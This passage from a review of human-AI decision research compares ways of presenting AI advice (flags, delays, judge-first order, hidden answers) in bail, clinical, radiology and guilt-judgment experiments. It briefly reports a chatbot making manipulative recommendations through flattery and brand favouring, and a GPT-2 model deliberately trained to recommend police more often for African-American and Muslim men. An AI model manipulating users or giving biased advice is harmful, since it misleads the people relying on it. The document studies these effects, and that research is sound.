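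### A flag instead of a recommendation

All these changes left the recommendation itself intact. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) changed the form of the advice and found a much larger effect.

The researchers showed 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to either send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

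One group decided without AI. The others saw advice from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers had used only 2,000 short example sentences to train one version to suggest the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. The other version treated the groups alike. Among those who saw advice, some were given a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", when the model would have recommended the police, and no flag when it would have recommended medical help.

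Without AI, participants showed no clear bias. With the biased recommendations, clinicians were more likely to call the police for African-American men than for white men, with an odds ratio of 1.54. At that ratio, if they called the police for 30% of white men, they would call for about 40% of African-American men in the same situations. The odds ratio for Muslim men was 1.49, and non-experts showed similar effects. With biased flags instead of recommendations, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant bias.

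Adam and colleagues also measured how much the AI's advice to call the police raised the odds that people did so. An odds ratio of 1 means the advice made no difference.

| Participants | AI | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Unbiased | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians | Biased | 2.82 | 0.87 (not significant) |
| Non-experts | Unbiased | 2.87 | 1.18 (not significant) |
| Non-experts | Biased | 3.82 | 0.99 (not significant) |

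If a clinician would otherwise call the police in 30% of cases, an odds ratio of 2.82 raises this to about 55%. Some of that agreement might have happened without any advice, but this can't easily explain the difference between the two columns, because the flags came from the same models. The difference is far too large to be due to chance for the biased model. It is less certain for clinicians with the unbiased model, because the 95% confidence intervals (1.76 to 4.25 and 1.04 to 2.38) overlap.

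Clinicians appeared to judge the flags independently, using those from the fair model and ignoring those from the biased one. Nadis (2022) reports in *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* that they did not know which model they had, or even that a model could be biased. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model recommended calling the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. The non-experts' results are simpler to explain because they paid little attention to flags from either model. This protected them from the biased model's influence, but they also missed any help the fair one could have given.

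### Did the flag change the wording or the content?

Hammaad Adam explains in Nadis's article that an instruction leaves little room for doubt, while a description "leaves room for a participant's own interpretation". If he is right, an institution could protect people's judgment by phrasing the same advice more gently. But the flag also gave people less advice, so the gentler wording may not account for the whole effect.

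A recommendation to call the police implies that the risk of violence is high enough to justify it. A flag for "risk of violence" might mean a 20% risk or a 70% risk, and the participant has to decide whether that justifies calling the police. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI advice, similarly argues that a system that recommends an action has to build in value judgments, whereas one that describes a situation leaves more of them to the person. The flag still involves a value judgment, since somebody had to decide how much risk would trigger it.

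In this experiment the instructions closed part of that gap. They told participants to call the police if the man might turn violent, so a flag for violence pointed fairly directly to the police. The calls without a flag are a bigger problem for Adam's explanation. One group saw a recommendation for every call, while the other saw nothing when the model's output pointed to medical help, and may not have read the missing flag as advice.

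Nadis also reports Adam's hiring example, which changes the content of the advice even more. Instead of telling an employer to reject an applicant, a system could flag a "possible lack of experience". This gives the employer a specific claim to check against the CV rather than a verdict to agree with.

Researchers could isolate the effect of wording by giving two groups advice on every call, with one told "you should call for police help" and the other "you may wish to consider calling for police help". That would come close to testing an advisory label. The experiment by Adam and colleagues instead supports removing the recommended action and keeping the description. In Dane County, the commissioner would then see the risk scores but not the suggestion of cash bail. The scores might still act as anchors because, unlike Adam's flags, they are numbers. The German bankers who saw only the AI's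 risk rating still moved their judgments towards it.

### Which changes reduced deference

The experiments measured different things, so their results do not fit on one scale, but the differences in direction are clear.

| Change in presentation | Effect on deference |
|---|---|
| Adding Wisconsin's warnings | No effect on bail decisions |
| Disclosing the bank's interest | Choices of the worse fund, when the chatbot promoted it, went from 65.6% to 64.8% |
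| Sharing responsibility equally, or adding reminders at disagreements | More doctors' revisions after seeing the AI's diagnosis |
| Adding explanations | Agreement rose from 73% to 75% overall, and from 44.0% to 55.5% for rejections on matters of opinion |
| Replacing a biased AI's recommendation with a flag | Odds ratio for following it fell from 2.82 to 0.87 for clinicians and from 3.82 to 0.99 for non-experts |

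Only the flag greatly reduced deference, and it did so by removing something from the advice. The warnings and the disclosure added information but left the recommendation in place, as the word "advisory" does. The strong graphical warnings made people follow the machine less, but also made them reject more of its good advice.

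## Delaying the AI's view without requiring a first answer

The flag changed what the AI's advice contained. An institution could instead leave the advice as it is and show it later. In Dane County, the file could open without the recommendation of cash bail, so that the commissioner could read the arresting officer's affidavit first. This would give her a chance to form her own view, but she might wait for the recommendation to appear instead.

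An institution can impose a fixed wait before showing the recommendation, show it only on request, or use partial display, which shows some of the AI's output, such as its evidence, but not its answer. Each method can fail because the person may wait without thinking, request the recommendation as soon as the case opens, or guess the hidden answer from the evidence.

### Waiting, asking and answering first

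Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested making people wait for an AI's suggestions or ask for them, in an online experiment with 199 people in the United States. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested what to remove and what to replace it with, and included explanations. For a quarter of the meals, it suggested removing the wrong ingredient.

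In the ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion and the reasons for it appeared immediately. In the others, participants waited 30 seconds for them, clicked a button to see them, or answered first and could then revise their answer. Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing because they are meant to make people think before accepting advice. Some participants also worked without AI.

When the AI was wrong, people using the ordinary designs removed the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time. With the forcing designs, this fell to 48%, and the share who removed the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. People without AI chose the right one 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. For the full decision, which included the replacement, agreement with the wrong AI fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due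 to chance.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, but the experiment was too small to show that requiring a first answer adds nothing beyond the effect of waiting. Only about 44 people used each design, and each person saw three wrong suggestions with it. Trials that directly compare AI-first with judge-first order are better evidence.

The forcing designs did not improve decisions overall. Across all the meals, people removed the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% with the ordinary designs. They did 19 percentage points better on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, so they must have done worse on the rest. If *x* is the change in accuracy where the AI was right,

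$$0.25 \times 19 + 0.75 \times x \approx 1, \qquad \text{so } x \approx -5$$

People also rejected more good advice. If the AI had been wrong in only 5% of cases and people had behaved the same way, the forcing designs would have lowered overall accuracy by about 4 points.

### Who benefits, and who minds

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). On average they also liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, but these differences were not statistically significant. Participants who liked and trusted their system most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chose the design its doctors preferred could therefore end up with the one that protects least against the AI's errors.

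Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants into high and low groups. They conclude that the forcing designs mainly helped the high group. When the AI was wrong, correct answers for the full decision rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group, where the change was not significant. But for the choice of what to remove, both groups improved significantly and by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. The difference between the groups is therefore less certain than they suggest.

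Surprisingly, people who enjoy thinking liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones, while people who enjoy it less rated the two kinds about the same.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on judging the risk of violence in psychiatry, a very different task from choosing ingredients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

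### Letting the system choose when to show its answer

If the best design depends on the person and the case, a system could choose between designs as it goes. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built such a system using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from feedback which actions lead to the best results. They first had 142 people choose exercises for fictitious patients and randomly varied the AI help: a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, help on request, or no help. The program then learned from these data which type to offer, based on how certain the AI was, how much the person seemed to know and how much they enjoyed thinking.

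In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants made better decisions when the program chose their help to improve accuracy than when they got any other kind of support. According to Harvard's engineering school, the person and the AI together often did better than either would have alone. Programs that chose help to teach people the task were less successful, producing more learning than the accuracy program only in the first experiment and only among people low in need for cognition.

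Showing the AI's recommendations only on request also had a weakness. People low in need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking less, seldom asked for help, while those high in it were more than twice as eager to ask. If a court showed its AI's recommendations only on request, the AI's influence on a defendant's case could depend on the judge's temperament.

A system that withholds its answer when it is uncertain protects independent judgment where the advice is most likely to be wrong, but not when the AI is confident and mistaken. Users may also work out that the system withholds uncertain answers, and then trust the ones they see even more. The program's goal was accuracy, which gave no reason to limit the AI's influence when that influence improved decisions.

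*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) compares help that people request with help that a learned program chooses to show. It reports that the program's choices were more beneficial whenever people followed the advice. This condition matters for an advisory system because its users are free not to follow the advice.

### Showing the evidence but not the answer

Le and colleagues tested partial display by asking 302 people whether the price of a house was low, medium or high. Everyone saw facts about the house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the AI's answer and the evidence for and against it. A second group saw the same evidence without the answer. A third group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without the answer. The AI was wrong about six of the twelve houses.

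| What people saw | Matched the AI when it was wrong | Differed from the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and its evidence | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence for the hidden answer | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for every price | 53% | 24% |

Hiding the answer greatly reduced agreement with the AI's mistakes. (The first column counts matches rather than changes of mind, and someone guessing at random would match a wrong answer a third of the time.) But people who saw only the evidence for the hidden answer also missed much of the AI's good advice. In a follow-up experiment where participants explained their choices, they often found this evidence hard to interpret and relied on the facts about the house instead.

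Showing the evidence for every price avoided most of that loss without taking people any longer, but it didn't remove the AI's influence. For one house whose correct price was high, the evidence strongly favoured a medium price, and everyone in that group of the follow-up chose medium.

Whether partial display is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose it is right in 90 of 100 cases and people match it at the same rates as in the table. People who see the answer will reject good advice or share the AI's mistake in about 23 cases, compared with about 27 for those who see evidence for every price and more than 40 for those who see evidence for the hidden answer. Le and colleagues' AI was wrong half the time, which made hiding its answer look better than it usually would.

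### Is it the delay or the thinking time?

Delay is supposed to work by giving people time to think. If so, extra time might help even when the AI's answer is already visible.

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied how long 47 people had to predict whether students would pass a class. Participants first practised on 15 students and learned that the AI was 85% accurate. They then had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each new student, with the AI's prediction on the screen throughout. For eight students of medium difficulty, the researchers had secretly reversed a correct prediction. Participants disagreed with these false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the other predictions about 10% of the time, however long they had.

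This supports the idea that people need time to move away from an anchor, but the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of 15 extra seconds runs from about 1.5 to 27 percentage points.

A second experiment, with 479 people, was less encouraging. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people who saw its prediction were right 37.5% of the time if they had 25 seconds and 36.4% if they had a fixed 18 seconds. People who had 25 seconds and no AI were right 61.8% of the time. Extra time therefore did little to undo the effect of seeing the wrong answer. Accuracy rose to 43.8% when people had 25 seconds and also learned that the AI's confidence was low, but Rastogi and colleagues could not separate the effect of the time from the effect of that information.

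People who think longer don't always defer less to AI. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people facing higher stakes took longer to decide but tended to follow wrong advice more often. They may have spent the extra time looking for reasons to agree with the AI, as selective accessibility would predict.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested pauses before and after the AI's answer. Participants answered a science question, saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own. When a participant's trust in the AI was low, one version showed a message for ten seconds saying the AI was thinking, then revealed its answer. This had little effect. When trust was high, another version revealed the answer and then made the participant wait ten seconds before deciding, which reduced over-reliance.

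The two pauses had different purposes, so the results don't show that a pause works only after the answer appears. The early pause was meant to help people who distrusted the AI accept good advice, and the late one to keep people who trusted it from accepting bad advice. Participants had also answered the question before the early pause began, so they had less to gain from thinking during it.

### What the pathologists' countdown measured

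If extra time weakens the AI's influence, time pressure should strengthen it. Rosbach and colleagues gave their 28 pathology experts a ten-second countdown for half of the tissue images. The average weight on the AI's advice was 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it.

The experts worked in the AI-first order, even though they had given their first answers two weeks earlier, because the AI's estimate was on the screen beside the image when they returned. Like the experiments on predicting students' results, this one varied how long people had with the AI's answer in view, not how long they waited to see it.

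The weights also come from a modified formula that measures the size of a change but not its direction:

$$\frac{|\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}|}{|\text{final answer} - \text{advice}| + |\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}|}$$

Suppose an expert first estimates that 40% of the cells are tumour cells, then sees an AI estimate of 60% and answers 30%. She has moved away from the AI's estimate, but the formula still gives her a positive weight of 10/(30 + 10) = 0.25. Ordinary inconsistency between an expert's first and second estimates also produces a positive weight, so a countdown could raise the weights just by making people less consistent.

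Rosbach and colleagues also used a regression that accounts for direction. It gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 overall, 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. Even these figures may be too high. The AI and the expert both estimated from the same cells, so the AI's estimate would partly predict the expert's second answer even if she never saw it. A group that made both estimates without AI would have shown how much of the weight to subtract.

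The finding that time pressure increases the AI's influence is plausible but uncertain, especially since Röseler and colleagues found no effect of time limits in four studies of anchoring. The experts' estimates were more accurate on average with the AI than without it, which is one reason some people object to calling such deference a bias.

### The cost of delay, and how to test it

The time lost to a fixed wait depends on how the user spends it. A radiologist who reads 100 scans a day, with a 30-second wait for each, loses 50 minutes if she does nothing useful in the meantime, but loses no time if she would have studied each scan for that long anyway.

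Showing the AI's advice only on request saves that time, but people may never see advice that would have helped them. Suppose a doctor working alone would get 20 of 100 diagnoses wrong, and the AI's advice would correct 15 of them. If she asks for advice in a random half of her cases, seven or eight of those 15 mistakes will remain. In practice she would probably ask when she felt unsure, which should catch more of her mistakes, but not the ones she feels confident about.

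None of these experiments separates the effect of delay from the effect of extra thinking time. In the experiment with meals, people who waited for the AI's suggestion also had 30 more seconds with the photograph. To separate the two effects, researchers could give everyone 60 seconds with each case, but show one group the AI's answer at the start and the other after 30 seconds. If the second group followed fewer wrong answers, the delay itself would have helped.

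Another group could look at a blank screen for 30 seconds, then see the case and the AI's answer together for 60 seconds. If this worked as well as reading the case during the wait, the benefit could not come from forming an early view, but it might come from annoyance with a slow machine. The researchers would also need a group without AI, to find out how often people give the same wrong answers as the AI without seeing them.

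## The case for judging before seeing the AI's view

A 30-second wait gives a bail commissioner time to form her own view of a defendant, but nobody can tell afterwards whether she did. The county could instead make her enter a decision (signature bond or cash bail) before she sees the recommendation. She could then keep or change her decision.

The AI's recommendation can't influence a decision that a judge makes before seeing it, so her first decision is independent by the definition used here. Writing that decision down also gives her a position to defend. If the AI recommends something different, she has to notice the disagreement and deliberately change her mind to follow it. The record also lets other people see what the AI changed. If she enters a signature bond and then imposes cash bail, a defence lawyer can ask what persuaded her. If she had seen the recommendation first, the lawyer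 would have no sign that it had changed her decision.

The AI can still influence the first answer, though. Raji and Liu warned that a commissioner in the Dane County trial might learn what the formula tends to recommend and apply it before seeing the next recommendation.

The design comes from judge-advisor experiments on human advice. Researchers later used it with AI, and some of the evidence that people resist algorithms comes from such experiments. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Grgić-Hlača and others in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer program's prediction and learned that the program was right 68% of the time. Participants seldom changed their answers. Agudo and colleagues suspected this was partly because the program's prediction came second, whereas officials who use such tools at work usually see it first.

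### Judging guilt with a mistaken AI

Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiment on RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalan prisons, whose users confirm or change its rating without first recording their own. They recruited 150 people in Spain, nearly all with no background in law, and gave each three criminal cases: a homicide, a threat and a trespass. Each case came with seven witness statements, all pointing towards guilt or all towards innocence, although two were somewhat ambiguous. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

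In the AI-first group, 76 people saw the AI's rating and confirmed it or changed it to high, medium or low. The rating then disappeared, and they gave their own judgment on the same three-point scale. The 74 people in the judge-first group gave their own judgment first, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it. This table shows how many people in each group gave the answer the witnesses supported when the AI was wrong.

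| Step | Judge-first group | AI-first group |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, with the AI's rating off the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

Two-thirds of people who had not yet seen the AI's wrong rating judged the case correctly, compared with just over a third of those who had. The rating was no longer on the screen when the second group gave their judgment, so removing it did not undo its effect.

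When the AI was right, the advantage reversed: 63.2% of the AI-first group judged both of those cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of the judge-first group. Because the AI-first group had seen good advice and the judge-first group had not yet seen any, this difference doesn't mean that judging first made people worse at the task.

Both figures look low because a participant had to get two cases right. If people judge each case correctly with probability *p*, and success in one case is unrelated to success in the other, they get both right with probability *p*²:

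$$p^2 = 0.351 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.59, \qquad\qquad p^2 = 0.632 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.79$$

People judged a case correctly about 60 to 65% of the time before seeing the AI's rating, about 80% of the time after seeing a correct rating, and 37% of the time after seeing an incorrect one. Incorrect ratings lowered accuracy at least as much as correct ones raised it.

The judge-first group then saw the wrong rating too, and their accuracy fell from 66.2% to 43.2%, meaning 17 fewer of the 74 people were correct. They were still nine points more accurate than the AI-first group at the same step, but chance could explain this difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 points in the AI-first group's favour to about 25 points in the judge-first group's.

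Only 10 people in the judge-first group ended up with the AI's wrong rating, and 32 gave the right one, so the other 32 must have chosen "medium". Counting only the people who agreed with the AI's mistake would miss most of the damage. Moving to the middle was not foolish, though, because the AI had been right in both earlier cases and nobody had told the participants how often it made mistakes.

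### The same test on a finer scale

With only three possible answers, the experiment could not detect small shifts in opinion. Agudo and colleagues therefore ran a larger, preregistered experiment with 260 Spanish speakers from several countries. Each person judged nine cases, and the AI was wrong in three. The researchers dropped the ambiguous witness statements, which made the right answer more obvious. Participants now rated the probability of guilt from 0 (low) to 100 (high).

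| Witnesses pointed to | AI's rating | Judge-first group | AI-first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence | Wrong | 18.1 | 28.2 |
| Guilt | Wrong | 79.8 | 70.8 |
| Innocence | Right | 18.9 | 16.9 |
| Guilt | Right | 77.8 | 81.3 |

The judge-first group gave these answers before seeing the AI's rating, so their figures show what people thought unaided. A wrong rating shifted the AI-first group's judgments by 9 or 10 points, even though every witness contradicted it. A correct rating shifted them by only 2 to 4 points, and neither shift was statistically significant.

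Agudo and colleagues conclude that correct AI support helps less than it may seem to, while incorrect support does serious harm. But the correct ratings had little room to improve judgments, as the cases where the witnesses pointed to innocence show. If people take a "low" rating to mean 10 on the scale and a "high" one to mean 90, the incorrect rating moved judgments in those cases about 10 points out of a possible 72 (14%). The correct rating moved them 2 points out of a possible 9 (22%). People may have given correct advice as much weight as incorrect advice, but needed it less because the cases were easy.

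As before, the benefit of judging first disappeared once everyone had seen the AI's rating. When they confirmed or changed the wrong ratings, 31.3% of the judge-first group and 29.5% of the AI-first group got all three cases right. The shares who accepted at least one wrong rating were also close, at 21.1% and 24.2%.

### The first judgment and the final decision

In both experiments, judging before seeing the AI's view protected people's first judgment but did not measurably protect their final decision. In court, the final decision determines what happens to the defendant. If a judge correctly decides that he is innocent but changes her mind after seeing the AI's rating, her first answer helps him only if someone else looks at it and asks why she abandoned it.

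This distinction explains how supporters and critics of the judge-first order can cite the same research. Judging first clearly gives a court evidence of what its judges think, because whenever the AI was wrong, judgments made before seeing its view were closer to what the witnesses said. But Agudo's experiments give little reason to expect that judging first would also reduce the number of wrong verdicts.

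The buttons may partly explain this result. Even people who had just judged a case themselves had to finish it by confirming or modifying the AI's rating, rather than by choosing whether to keep their own answer. Confirming took one click, while modifying meant opening a list and choosing from it. This matched how officials use such tools, but it made the AI's rating the starting point again, when the person's first answer was supposed to be.

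### Radiologists who kept their first answers

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, which runs pet healthcare services. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI estimated its confidence in each finding and put a red triangle beside those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded their diagnoses first, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's output and could revise their own answers.

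Final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the AI-first group and 89% in the judge-first group. The gap looks small because most findings are absent from most X-rays, and everyone agrees that they are absent. When the AI flagged a finding, AI-first radiologists reported it 71% of the time and judge-first radiologists 65%.

The red triangles provide a neater test, because a finding at 59% confidence is hardly different from one at 60%, but only the one at 60% gets a triangle. This table shows how often radiologists reported findings just below and just above the cut-off.

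| AI's confidence | Red triangle | AI-first group | Judge-first group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 59% | No | 20% | 25% |
| 60 to 65% | Yes | 48% | 40% |

The rate rose by 28 points in the AI-first group and by 15 in the judge-first group. Some of the rise may reflect real differences between the findings, but both groups looked at the same images, so those differences can't explain why the rise was nearly twice as large in the AI-first group. The radiologists who saw the triangles from the start seem to have relied on them more.

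The group that saw the AI's view first (the AI-first group) relied on it whether it was right or wrong. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, this group was more accurate than the other when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). Across all findings, the two groups' accuracy was 91% and 90%, and the AI alone scored 94%. So the order changed how much influence the AI had but hardly changed overall accuracy.

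The extra influence came mostly from findings that were not urgent. For critical findings, which need immediate care, the radiologists reported 67% of those the AI flagged when they saw its view first and 65% when they judged first. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people tried harder when a finding was critical. If so, the order matters least when a mistake would be most serious, but this comparison is tentative because the study had so few radiologists.

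Judging first took no longer on average, with both groups spending about 190 seconds per image. The judge-first radiologists said that the AI had been useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group, and felt that it slowed them down. Their low rating was partly justified, since they made very little use of the AI.

### Pretrial risk and skin disease

The results for bail decisions are mixed. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019), participants estimated the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. Agudo and colleagues report that participants who made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, and then revised it, were the most accurate, ahead of both those who saw the algorithm's estimate first and those who never saw it. Agudo and colleagues' own experiments found no such gain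 in the final answer. Fogliato and colleagues describe the gain in Green and Chen's study as marginal, and they mention a similar earlier experiment of their own in which the order affected neither anchoring nor accuracy.

A much larger experiment on diagnosing skin disease found that the order made no detectable difference to final accuracy. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; revised version published in Nature Medicine, August 2026). The lay people decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI classified 10 of them correctly. The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in each photograph without a list of options. The researchers randomly assigned people to the judge-first or AI-first order and to one of four ways of presenting the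 AI's prediction, including a written explanation from a large language model.

The judge-first group answered alone and then with the AI, while the AI-first group answered with the AI and then again with the AI's prediction hidden. This gave both groups the same information and the same number of chances to think. In the second round, the groups' accuracy differed by 0.5 percentage points among lay people and by 2 points among physicians. The confidence intervals rule out a gap of more than about 3 points for lay people but allow one of up to 9 points for physicians.

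Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, because more people were deferential when the AI's came first. They call people deferential if they gave right answers only when the AI was right. The share of lay people in this category was 8.4 points higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for other factors. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, for those who saw the language model's explanations. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department at Columbia University (DBMI), presents this as the weak point in physicians' resistance to bad advice, arguing that their ability to catch an AI's errors depends on "thinking for themselves first".

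The evidence for physicians is weaker than it sounds. With eight combinations of order and presentation, each group had about 19 physicians, so a 19-percentage-point difference between two groups amounts to three or four people.

The measure also has trouble separating deference from difficulty. Working alone, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and the AI was wrong about two or three of each physician's 12 cases. A physician who ignored the AI completely and worked at that rate would miss all of those cases anyway with a probability of

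$$0.885^2 \approx 0.78 \quad \text{for two cases, or} \quad 0.885^3 \approx 0.69 \quad \text{for three}$$

Most physicians could therefore count as deferential without having deferred. Because assignment was random, this should affect both orders equally, so it can't by itself explain an increase, but it makes the overall level of deference hard to interpret. The same low starting point weakens the more reassuring finding that wrong advice hardly affected physicians, because they had very little accuracy to lose.

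### Where forcing people to think did not help

In the experiment with meals and carbohydrates, having people answer before they saw the AI's view did not reliably work better than the other cognitive forcing designs. Some tests of such designs have found no benefit.

The most relevant of these is a psychiatric experiment with 373 people, which Shrika Vejandla and colleagues published in Scientific Reports in 2026 and Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite. In it, three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations. Three years earlier, *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* had noted that nobody had explored how deciding first or delaying the AI's view might affect psychiatric care. The experiment's result, as reported, covers the three measures together, so it is stronger evidence against forcing in general than against having people answer first.

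Bias may be especially hard to catch by answering first. In Adam and colleagues' hotline experiment, the biased model suggested calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Suppose an official decides to send medical help, then sees a recommendation to call the police and wonders whether she has underestimated the danger. She can't tell from that one call that the AI would have recommended medical help for a white man in the same state. Because she answered first, she knows that she disagrees with the AI, but she can find a plausible reason for each disagreement and still end up treating one group worse.

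Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found that requiring more effort from people does not always protect them better. They built a program that monitors a chatbot conversation and warns the user about manipulative tactics, such as flattery or favouring a brand. Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations. With warnings at the moment of manipulation, they followed 53.7%. When they also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not reliably different from either figure. Each group had only 30 people, so writing a response might have helped a little or done some harm. Participants were also reacting to a warning rather than giving their own first answer to the question.

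Forcing measures may even make automation bias worse, as they did in research cited in *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models.

### When the first answer becomes the anchor

A person's own first answer can also act as an anchor. Judging first may protect her from the AI's mistakes by making her less willing to change her answer, even when it is wrong.

In the clearest example, the veterinary radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 findings after seeing the AI's view, or 5% of the findings on which they and the AI had disagreed. Nearly all the changes moved towards the AI's view, so the radiologists did not distrust it completely, but they seldom reopened a diagnosis.

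This would be fine if they had usually been right, but the published figures suggest otherwise. Their final diagnoses matched the AI's on 89% of findings, which leaves 11% on which they disagreed. When two yes-or-no answers disagree, exactly one of them is right. If *a* is the percentage of all findings on which only the AI was right, and *r* the percentage on which only the radiologist was right, then

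$$a + r = 11, \qquad a - r = 94 - 90 = 4, \qquad \text{so } a = 7.5 \text{ and } r = 3.5$$

The AI was therefore right in about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. This is only a rough estimate, because the published percentages are rounded and "right" means agreeing with most of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists on deliberately difficult images. Still, it suggests that these radiologists would have done better to change their minds more often. The AI-first radiologists also kept wrong answers in many disagreements, so judging first was not the only cause.

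Fogliato and colleagues mention several reasons why people might stick to a first answer: returning to a finished task takes effort, holding two conflicting views is uncomfortable, and people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already think. They also cite research showing that people feel more regret after reversing a decision, even when the reversal improves the result. A radiologist who has just filled in 33 answers also wants to move on to the next dog's images.

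Psychologists who receive AI advice show a similar preference for their own views. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024), psychologists put more trust in an AI's recommendations about which patients needed what care, and were more likely to accept them, when these matched their own judgment. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when the AI disagreed with them. This preference helps when the AI is wrong. But when the psychologist is wrong, advice that matches her judgment can only make her more confident, and she is less likely to accept the advice that could correct her.

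The judge who wrote down 20 months, saw an AI suggestion of 32 and ended at 23 illustrates the trade-off. If 20 months was the appropriate sentence, giving the AI's suggestion little weight kept her error to 3 months, instead of the 12 she would have reached by adopting it. If 32 months was appropriate, she ended 9 months short. If writing down an answer first makes a judge give advice less weight, whether that helps or harms depends on whether the judge or the AI is more often right, and by how much. Writing down an answer doesn't by itself help her tell which situation she is in.

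Judging first may also change how people respond when the AI disagrees with them. When the veterinary radiologists reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those in the AI-first group said they would ask a colleague for a second opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% in the judge-first group. These rates varied widely between individuals. But if the difference is real, people who have already committed to a judgment are less likely to treat the AI's disagreement as a reason to check with a colleague, which would often settle the matter.

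### Rules that could make a first answer count

Most of these experiments asked people for a first answer and then did nothing with it. An institution could do more.

An organisation could start by logging each person's first answer, the AI's view and the final decision, with the time of each, and by blocking later edits to the first answer. Once the outcome is known, it can count how often people gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong, and how often they kept a wrong answer when the AI was right. It can't learn either from the rate at which people agree with the AI. In bail cases, some outcomes would remain unknown.

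A log can also show a pattern that nobody could notice in a single case. Suppose hotline staff change their first answer from medical help to the police in 4 of every 100 calls about white men and 12 of every 100 about African-American men. Each change might have a sensible explanation, but the difference would be a good reason to examine the AI. The psychiatric experiment suggests that staff would not correct for the bias themselves, so someone else has to check the log for it.

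The final screen should probably start with the person's own answer and ask whether she wants to change it. Agudo's participants had to confirm or modify the AI's rating, while the radiologists went back to their own diagnoses, and the contrast suggests that the starting answer matters. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this, and the radiologists' reluctance to revise suggests that starting with people's own answers can make them favour those answers too much.

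A requirement to give reasons can also favour one side, depending on when it applies. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists might have to explain in writing why they disagree with a confident AI about a critical finding, much as judges explain departures from sentencing guidelines. Disagreeing would then take more work than agreeing, which would push people towards the AI's view. Alabama's judges moved closer to their guidelines when they had to justify departures. Requiring reasons only when someone abandons her first answer would push her towards keeping it. To avoid favouring either side, the rule could require a sentence of explanation whenever her first answer differs from the AI's view, whichever she chooses. Mark Bennett's proposal for federal sentencing would work similarly.

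Many institutions require a second person's approval, but only for decisions against the tool. Agudo and colleagues note that when a Catalan official changes a RisCanvi rating, someone else has to validate the change, which may be another reason officials so rarely make one. Fogliato and colleagues describe a similar rule at a child welfare hotline, where staff need a supervisor's approval to dismiss a call about a child at high risk. Such rules make sense if wrongly dismissing a call is much worse than wrongly investigating one, but they don't protect independent judgment.

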